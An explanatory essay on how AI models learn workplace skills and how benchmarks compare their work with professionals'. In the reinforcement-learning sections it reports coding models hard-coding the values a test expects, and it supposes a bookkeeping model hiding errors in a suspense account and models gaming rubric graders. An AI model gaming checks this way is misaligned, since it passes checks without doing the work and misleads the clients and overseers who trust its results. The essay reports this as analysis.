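Small collections are a problem because models learn a fact reliably only after seeing it many times. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about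 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

Kandpal and colleagues looked at how people did, to check whether questions about obscure things are just harder. People given the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, which the first model had mostly got wrong.

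Collecting more web text is a slow way to teach models rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that separately gathered collections cover the same subjects well and the same subjects poorly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models recall more rare facts, but on that trend a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about them competitively. The models tested are old, but the difficulty is general. For example, a discount that a supplier mentions in one email is rarer than anything in the trivia test.

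One remedy is to produce the repetition artificially. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) had a language model write about the connections between the people, places and ideas in 265 articles and books. The originals totalled 1.3 million tokens, and the new text totalled 455 million. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new text and asked it multiple-choice questions about the originals without showing it the originals. Its accuracy rose from 39 to 56 percent. Training on the originals alone gave no improvement. A model can therefore learn from a small archive if the developer first has the same facts restated in many ways.

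The other remedy is retrieval, in which a search program puts relevant documents into the model's input. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval makes accuracy depend much less on how often a fact appeared in the training data. For most facts about a client, it is cheaper than any training, and errors are easier to correct. It helps less with what Patel's transcript editor has learned, because that isn't written down anywhere.

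### Learning on the job without forgetting

Developers have several substitutes for learning on the job. An agent can keep notes in a file, or a developer can give the model a longer context window, which lets it take in more text at once. Transformer puts the longest windows at one to two million tokens. Patel found that models improve within a session. After he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next ones became good, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summaries of a session preserve some of what the model learned but lose details. Patel complained that a coding agent would undo an improvement to the code that they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

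Another substitute, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional numbers. A grid of parameters with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Because the original stays intact, the developer can later remove the addition. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for changing a recipe but would not turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

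Researchers who want the model itself to keep changing have tried to protect what it knows. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts their methods into replay, limits on how far important parameters may move, and extra capacity for new skills. The best-known method of limiting movement, which DeepMind published in 2017, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

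Here θ_i* is a parameter's old value, θ_i is its new value, F_i measures how much earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Parameters that hardly affected the old tasks can change freely, but changing an important one adds a large penalty. The problem is difficult because a model that has learned many tasks has fewer parameters left that can change freely.

Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, divides a model into parts that update at different speeds. Fast parts respond to immediate context, while slow ones preserve stable patterns. A prototype called Hope predicted text better than a standard model of similar size and did well at finding details in long documents. But according to the publication Transformer, Hope had 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and the tests did not examine whether it could acquire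 new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made the model forget a little less. The lead author, Ali Behrouz, said he doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

A method that keeps updating a model's parameters would not suit every employer, even if it worked. Gabe Goodhart of IBM pointed out that businesses trust a model partly because its parameters do not change, so it keeps handling the tasks it already handles. If a payroll system changes with every user's corrections, someone has to keep testing it.

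So far, developers can add large bodies of text to a model and teach it facts from small ones. Patel's objection is about skill that grows with practice in one workplace, and none of these experiments shows a model gaining that skill as a new employee would. In June 2025, he estimated a 50% chance that models would be able to do this by 2032.

### Paying experts for demonstrations and ratings

Demonstrations and ratings became the standard way to train a model on people's work after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict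 the rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88 percent of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Scores on some standard tests fell, but mixing pretraining text back in limited the drop, much as replay does.

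InstructGPT shows that a little human work can change how a model uses what it has already learned. It is weaker evidence that ratings can add expertise, because the contractors were not teaching law or accounting. Douglas said such ratings bring a model's output closer to what people want but do not necessarily make it better at difficult work. He thought people are poor judges of which answer is better, partly because length misleads them.

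Developers now hire subject experts. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributed much recent progress on tests to "billions of dollars" paid to doctors, people with PhDs and other experts for questions, answers and worked reasoning. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Other companies sell simulated workplaces, called environments, where an AI model can practise using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.

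Recordings of people using computers are scarcer than text. The internet has few videos of ordinary office work that also log each click and keystroke. Patel gave this as a reason to doubt that reliable computer-using agents would arrive by the end of 2026. Wang and colleagues (2025) built an open collection of such recordings for *OpenCUA*. Annotators did about 22,600 tasks in more than 200 applications and websites while software logged the screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent trained on the recordings completed about 35 percent of tasks in a standard test of computer use. Thousands of demonstrations can therefore teach a fair amount, though Douglas imagined training on "every screen in America", which would provide far more data.

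The case for paying for all this is that it would cost little compared with what knowledge workers earn. O*NET lists roughly 19,000 tasks across all occupations. If teaching a model each task cost $10 million, the total would be about $190 billion. Patel estimates that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so the total would be less than 2 percent of one year's pay.

This sum relies on a catalogue of tasks, which leaves out whatever is peculiar to one workplace. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist talked about examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thought this missed the point because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own.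 Suppose again that training costs $10 million per task. If a model saves $1,000 a year on each of 100,000 clerks who code invoices, the training pays for itself within weeks. If only two people in one laboratory do the task, the same saving per person comes to $2,000 a year, which would never recover the cost of training.

Patel also argued that developers' spending on teaching models Excel in advance makes sense only if models won't soon learn on the job, in which case human-level AI is not close. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately, and Patel accepts this for browsers and other widely used tools. Even if he is right about human-level AI, models trained in advance could take over a large amount of standard work without ever learning as people do.

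### Reinforcement learning on checkable work

Each demonstration shows one way to do a task, and someone has to pay for it. If a computer can check the result, a model can instead learn from its own attempts. Douglas considered this the biggest change in the year before the interview and said it had given models expert-level performance in competitive programming and mathematics.

The method that DeepSeek used for its R1 models (2025) shows how it works. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest:

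advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model tries to reconcile a bank account eight times and succeeds twice. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73, the number of standard deviations its score is above the average, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token of the successful attempts more probable and every token of the failed ones less probable. DeepSeek applied this algorithm to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 16 to 71 percent.

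If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This is why pretraining matters to the method. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will have at least one success to learn from in about one of every 13 groups. At one success in ten thousand tries, that falls to fewer than one in a thousand groups. Douglas made the same point by contrasting language models, which can usually do some of the task already, with older game-playing programs, which made no progress for a long initial period.

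People disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Patel cited a study from Tsinghua University in which the original pretrained models, given enough attempts, solved as many problems as the versions trained further with reinforcement learning. On this view, reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find answers it could already produce. Douglas replied that the study probably used little computing power for reinforcement learning, and that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had exceeded human knowledge through reinforcement learning alone.

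For paid work, it may not matter much whether training creates a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. A model that gets a set of accounts right 2 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of producing at least one correct set in 256 attempts, but a client won't check 256 sets to find it. If training raises the rate to 80 percent, the model becomes useful.

A more serious problem is that a model may learn to satisfy the check without doing the work. Douglas described coding models that found out what a test was checking and wrote the expected values into the program. A bookkeeping model could similarly post the unexplained difference to a suspense account, which would make the ledger balance without correcting the error. A developer can forbid this trick, but writing a check that catches every trick may take as much expertise as doing the accounts.

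Longer tasks give fewer scores for the same amount of computation. Patel noted that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done well. Bricken answered that a model can practise the difficult parts separately once it has mastered the basics, as people do. Douglas thought that long tasks can be easier to judge, since it's simple to see whether a website stays up and whether people like it. He conceded that biology research cannot go faster than cells grow. Some professional work has the same limit, because a firm may not learn for years whether its tax advice would survive an inspection.

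Nobody outside the developers knows how much this method would improve with more computation. Pretraining has published scaling laws, but Patel could find no comparable public trend for reinforcement learning. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated from OpenAI's published charts that matching the gain between two generations of GPT would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate rests on a few data points from early models of this kind, so it justifies caution but is too weak to serve as a forecast.

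### Scoring work that has no answer key

Most professional work has no single right answer to check against. Douglas said models had improved so much more at software than at other things because tests can show whether code works, and no similar test exists for a great essay. He expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more steps that people can verify.

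Developers have tried to extend the method with rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should contain. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped to write more than 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists in training. A language model reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

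reward = Σ (w_k × c_k) / Σ w_k

The weight w_k is the importance of criterion k, and c_k is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. For example, a tax memo might be graded with five points for finding the right rule, three for applying it to the client's facts and two for stating what remains uncertain. A memo that finds the rule and states the uncertainty but gets the facts wrong earns seven of the ten points, a score of 0.7. On health questions, training with rubrics gave a relative improvement in scores of up to about 30 percent over training in which the grading model gave one overall mark.

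The results suggest that reinforcement learning can work outside mathematics and code. But rubrics still have a milder form of Polanyi's problem, because experts can only list what they can state. The grader is also a model, and the trained model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that as they trained models harder against an imperfect reward, the true quality of the answers rose for a while and then fell, even though the measured reward kept increasing. Similarly, a model trained with a rubric could learn to write memos that mention every uncertainty on the list, including several that don't apply.

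### Whether the supply of text will run out

Developers turned to experts and practice partly because they were using up existing text. In 2022, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Their 2024 paper, *Will We Run out of Data?*, revised this estimate because well-filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as books and articles, and because developers can train models on the same text several times with little loss. It put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

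That period has begun. Many leading developers don't publish how much text they use, but Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by other models. This is about an eighth of the central estimate of the supply of public text, so three more doublings would use up the rest. The supply can't be expected to grow fast enough to support many more increases like those of the past.

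The estimate leaves out private documents, messages and recordings, which contain much of the detail of office work. A shortage of public text therefore matters less for learning how firms handle invoices than for learning general knowledge. Access to the private material depends on whether its owners will share it.

Developers can also have models write new text. Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2024 that training on such text could lead to model collapse. They trained a small language model, used its output to train the next one, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, because a model samples unlikely things less often than they occur, and each generation lost more. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

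Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't throw away their old data. They worked out a simple case, fitting a straight-line relation to noisy data, in which each generation learns from data that the previous one labelled. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If the new data join the old, it is

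E_n = E_1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations the error is then 1.55 times its starting value instead of ten times, and it never exceeds 1.65 times. This is because the nth dataset makes up only 1/n of the total, and the effect of its noise is proportional to the square of that share. Experiments with small language models and image generators gave similar results. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

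Accumulation stops the decline, but it doesn't explain how synthetic text could improve a model. Improvement requires information from outside the model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this came from the original articles, and in reinforcement learning it comes from the check that separates right answers from wrong ones. If an accounting model writes a million practice ledgers and a program keeps only those that balance, the selection adds information that the model's raw output lacked.

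### From human data to experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods. They wrote that the best human data are nearly used up, and that imitation could not lead to discoveries people have yet to make.

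One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by training with a program that checks proofs. No group of experts could have written that many. But the checker is instant, costs little to run and is never wrong, and few offices have a comparable way to check their work.

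Silver and Sutton also criticised how developers use human ratings. When an expert grades a plan before anyone has carried it out, the agent can learn only what the expert already recognises as good. This criticism applies equally to rubrics. Silver and Sutton would rather reward the agent for measured consequences, so that a health assistant learns from its user's sleep and heart rate. In professional work, however, an agent trained this way would be practising on real clients and would sometimes learn by harming them.

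Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made a related proposal in a March 2026 paper. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they distinguish learning by observation, which works at large scale but confuses correlation with causation, from learning by action, which is grounded in real consequences but needs huge numbers of attempts. Animals constantly combine the two. In AI, engineers decide when each kind of training happens, and the paper proposes a control system that would decide instead. This is a design for future research, so the paper supports the claim that AI systems don't learn on their own more than it supports any date for fixing this.

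If models come to learn from their own work, developers will need access to workplaces more than they need contractors. Patel predicted in August 2026 that developers might subsidise companies that let models train on their sessions, and might refuse their best models to companies that don't. A company that switched to another developer would lose a model with months of experience of its business, which Patel compared to dismissing an employee and training a replacement from scratch. An accounting firm would have to weigh such an offer against its duty of confidentiality and the risk that its competitors would soon use a model trained on its clients' files.

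## Blind comparisons of AI work with professionals' work

A training experiment can show that a model has learned a fact or a skill, but not whether a client would pay for what it produces. To test that, researchers give models assignments from real occupations and ask people who know the work to judge the results. In the strictest studies, the judges compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. These studies bear directly on premise 2, that learning to predict records of work means learning to do it. The best models' scores range from about 16 to about 85 percent, depending mainly on the kind of work and the standard for passing.

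### Office work judged beside a professional's

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI describe a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. These include lawyers, accountants, nurses, film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and about five reviewers checked each one.

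A task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished work that the professional produced. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote in Excel. The model gets the customer's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. The median length of a task is five hours, and Patwardhan and colleagues give the average as seven hours in one part of their paper and nine and a half in another.

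For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI recruited other professionals from the same occupations to rank unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took them more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Pairs of judges agreed 71 percent of the time, so the rankings probably depended considerably on taste.

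Judges rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in September 2025, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5 percent. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some other sectors every model did badly. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 on plain text. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a person under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

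Work that lost a comparison was often still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals re-examine GPT-5's losing work. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, about 3 percent of all the ratings, were for work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. In 23 percent, the professionals preferred GPT-5's version after all, and in the rest they found it acceptable but weaker than the human version. Since GPT-5 won 39 percent of comparisons and so lost at most 61 percent, these ratings imply that at least 82 percent of its work was usable.

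Some losses came more from carelessness than from lack of skill. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost most often because of formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to convert its pages to images and check them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

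Scores have risen a good deal since. In slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) reported that the top model won or tied about 74 percent of comparisons with professionals. Brand and Burnham give the same figure for GPT-5.2 Pro (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9 percent for that model, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI labels these scores only as "wins or ties", and they may come from its automated grader, so 74 percent is the safer figure for judgments by people.

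Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes another score based on the same tasks, called GDPval-AA. According to Brand and Burnham, it had one language model compare the work of two others, with no professional's work involved. The result is an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one side beats the other:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

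In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version of this test. By the Elo formula, Sol would win about 56 percent of direct comparisons. Astra did better than Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index, but took only 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45. These Elo ratings rank models against one another, so they don't measure how often either model would match a professional.

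GDPval's main weakness is that its requests contain nearly all the information the model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of this by shortening the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where in a file to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or talking to other people. A good score therefore supports premise 2 for work that someone has already defined and documented, but does not settle the question for the work where premise 1 is most doubtful.

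### Text tasks from nearly every occupation

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered many more occupations than GDPval by using shorter tasks and doing without a professional's version of the work. The MIT researchers started with 18,786 tasks from O*NET and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, which left 63 percent. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of about 150 words each, with all the necessary information. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models had to answer in no more than 700 words.

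The judges had at least six months' experience in the occupation and came from Prolific, an online survey platform. Each rated five answers on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. Of 60,845 ratings, 60 percent were at least 7, 49.7 percent were at least 8, and 27 percent were 9. The judges saw no human answers, so an 8 depends on their idea of an average colleague's work and is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

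Success differed less between types of work than one might expect:

| Type of work | Usable without edits | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
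| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The result for installation and repair covers only the written parts of those jobs, such as writing up a fault, and not physical repairs such as fixing a boiler. The legal result is based on only 600 ratings. The models did no worse on long legal tasks than on short ones, so task length doesn't seem to explain the low score.

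Over all occupations, length did matter, but only a little. Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the share of answers usable without edits, and T is the time a person would need, in minutes. Minutes are the unit that fits the paper's averages. For the median task of 2.75 hours, the curve gives 60 percent with T in minutes and 71 percent with T in hours. The success rate is 70 percent for a five-minute task, 62 percent for a 90-minute task and 57 percent for a ten-hour task, so making a task 120 times longer lowers success by only 13 points.

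This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument that errors accumulate over long tasks. If every five minutes of work carried an independent 30 percent risk of a fatal error, a 90-minute task would succeed about once in 600 attempts. On software and research tasks, the testing organisation METR found that success declined four times as steeply with task length. At that rate, success would fall from 70 percent at five minutes to about 20 percent at ten hours. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the decline is steeper because METR's tasks more often have one correct result, as when finding a subtle bug.

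A less encouraging explanation is that the models wrote at most 700 words however long a person would have needed, so a ten-hour task was not necessarily a long one for the model. A job that fits into a 150-word brief and a two-page answer may also have little in common with ten hours of ordinary work. In addition, the judges only estimated the times, in most cases after reading the answers. Mertens and colleagues calculate that errors in these estimates could explain the whole difference from METR's slope only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

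The figure of 60 percent is an average over old and new, large and small models. The best models available in the second quarter of 2024 succeeded on about 60 percent of 90-minute tasks, and those available in the third quarter of 2025 succeeded on more than 70 percent. In the fitted statistical model, each year of newer releases multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by about 1.5. The same progress looks much faster when expressed as task length. Success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success rates greatly increases the length of task that models complete at any given rate. That length doubles every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates for this reason.

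They also extended the trend to 2030. A 60 percent success rate is equivalent to odds of 1.5. By January 2030, the odds on a 90-minute task would reach about 15, or a 94 percent success rate. For most tasks, they project success rates of 88 to 97 percent for usable answers, 85 to 96 percent for average quality and 78 to 91 percent for superior quality, depending on task length.

The projection extrapolates from 15 months of progress to more than four years ahead. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. It also depends on the assumed shape of the curve near the top, where there are few data, although a second formula gave similar results. Even if the projection is right, it covers only text tasks that come with all the information needed.

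### Design, video and audio projects

Many freelancers deliver something other than text. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on freelance projects. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI bought past work from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, and assembled 240 projects, each with the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects had taken an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200). Brand and Burnham consider them more realistic than GDPval's tasks because clients had commissioned the work.

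The selection leans heavily towards 3D models, architecture, graphic design, video and audio, partly because judges had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming for this reason. They also left out jobs that require working in a team or dealing with a client, such as tutoring.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI's work passes if it fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The evaluators know which work is the freelancer's. They took 11 minutes on average, far less than GDPval's judges. They agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but two people who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would also agree 94 percent of the time, because both would nearly always choose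 "fail". As a safeguard, Mazeika and colleagues audited every project that the evaluators had passed.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, and GPT-5 had 1.7 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher rates for newer models: 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put Fable 5 at 16.1 percent when he summarised the update in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*), a difference of less than one project. With 240 projects, chance could easily move Fable 5's rate by four points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the rise from 2.5 percent.

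Some of the rise comes from better working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software. For the July results, they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. But Opus 4.8 worked under nearly the same conditions as Fable 5, except for a smaller spending limit that reflected its lower price, so the difference between their results is mostly due to the model.

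The projects AI completed well in the 2025 tests were mainly audio editing, image generation, report writing, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. One agent separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and others designed logos and advertisements. The failures included floor plans that did not match the client's sketch, a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next, and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the deliverables they analysed, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted or unusable files in 18 percent.

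Fable 5 still had trouble with this kind of work. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's version much better than those of earlier models, but still unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center also published Fable 5's floor plan and animated advertisement, and concluded that a client would have rejected all three. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was untextured and misshapen.

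The models' pass rate here stayed flat or rose slightly as the time the freelancer had needed increased. Models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours.

### Finding the relevant information

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply roughly the files each task requires and no others, whereas an employee usually has to find the relevant files first. In APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from the company Mercor, the AI has to find them too. According to Brand and Burnham, investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created the tasks, which take an expert about two hours. In one task, the AI must decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder provided contains material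 on the breach and the law, but also files on an unrelated client and on other jurisdictions' privacy laws.

The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released several stronger models, so this score is a poor guide to what current models would achieve. It may also have been lower than the models of the time were capable of. Brand and Burnham suspected that agents would do better with ordinary programming tools than with the 79 special ones they had to manage. The task writers had also used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made the tasks less typical of the three professions.

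In APEX-Agents, a language model checks each answer against a list of facts rather than comparing it with a professional's work. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable for factual answers, but automated judging can be very inaccurate on other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. It ranked the models almost correctly, but its pass rates were two to three times as high as those from people. An agent that operates design software poorly will also struggle to inspect someone else's design with it.

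### Why the same model can score 85 percent and 6 percent

| Test | Typical time for a person | Material supplied | Judge | To pass, work must be | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | What the task needs | Professionals, blind | As good as a professional's | About 74% with human judges; 84.9% in OpenAI's latest table |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2.75 hours (median) | Everything, in about 150 words | Workers, shown only AI answers | Usable without edits | Over 70% on 90-minute tasks (2025) |
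| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Far more than needed | A language model with a list of facts | Correct on the listed facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | What the task needs | Trained evaluators | As good as a professional's | About 16% (July 2026) |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval and 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The standard for passing can't explain most of that gap, because both tests require work about as good as a professional's. The amount of context can't either, because both tests supply what the task needs and little else.

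Task length may explain some of the 79-point gap, but far from all of it. The freelance projects took about four times as long, and GDPval's own results do get worse with length. But longer projects within the Remote Labor Index were no less successful, and in the MIT data a tenfold increase in length goes with a drop of less than seven points. APEX-Agents has shorter tasks than GDPval but lower scores.

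The remaining difference is the kind of output. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the results are documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. A 3D ring or an animated film requires skilled use of graphical software and judgment about how the result looks. If the argument from human data is right, models should be weak here because recordings of such work are scarce. The argument also implies that a future model trained on enough recordings could improve quickly. The step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 shows how fast the rate can change.

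The pass mark explains more of the variation within each study. In Mertens and colleagues' study, the success rate drops from 60 to 27 percent if only answers better than an average worker's count. GPT-5's score on GDPval rises from 39 percent to at least 82 percent if merely usable work also counts. A firm that needs a first draft of an internal memo could reasonably use the higher figure, while a firm that sells reports to clients could reasonably use the lower one.

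Context probably accounts for some of the low scores on APEX-Agents, given how GPT-5 did on GDPval's shortened requests. Scores also depend on how researchers chose the tasks. Mertens and colleagues removed tasks on which a language model seemed unlikely to help, while Mercor made its tasks harder on purpose. Models of equal ability could therefore score 70 percent on Mertens and colleagues' tasks and 30 percent on Mercor's.

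### The work that remains after a high score

Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful in practice, but they argue that even near-perfect scores would not mean that a profession had been automated. In all three tests the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result, whereas an employee asks what the client really wants, gets comments on a draft, and has to keep company policy and other projects in mind.

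They have smaller doubts about GDPval in particular. More than half of its tasks depend on live web research, and about 5 percent are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write once the half-year is over. It is also unclear whether the judges assess work as a paying customer would or respond to how polished it looks.

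What Brand and Burnham expect from high scores is a change like the one programmers have already been through, in which people spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. Patwardhan and colleagues' paper allows a rough estimate of what the checking costs. If a professional has a model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

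time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R the time for the review, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the professional would need to do the task alone. On GDPval's 220 graded tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, a ninetieth of H, and w was 39 percent. Including the review and the time to redo the work that isn't good enough, the average is 360 minutes per task, so the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o, the professional would have taken longer than working alone.

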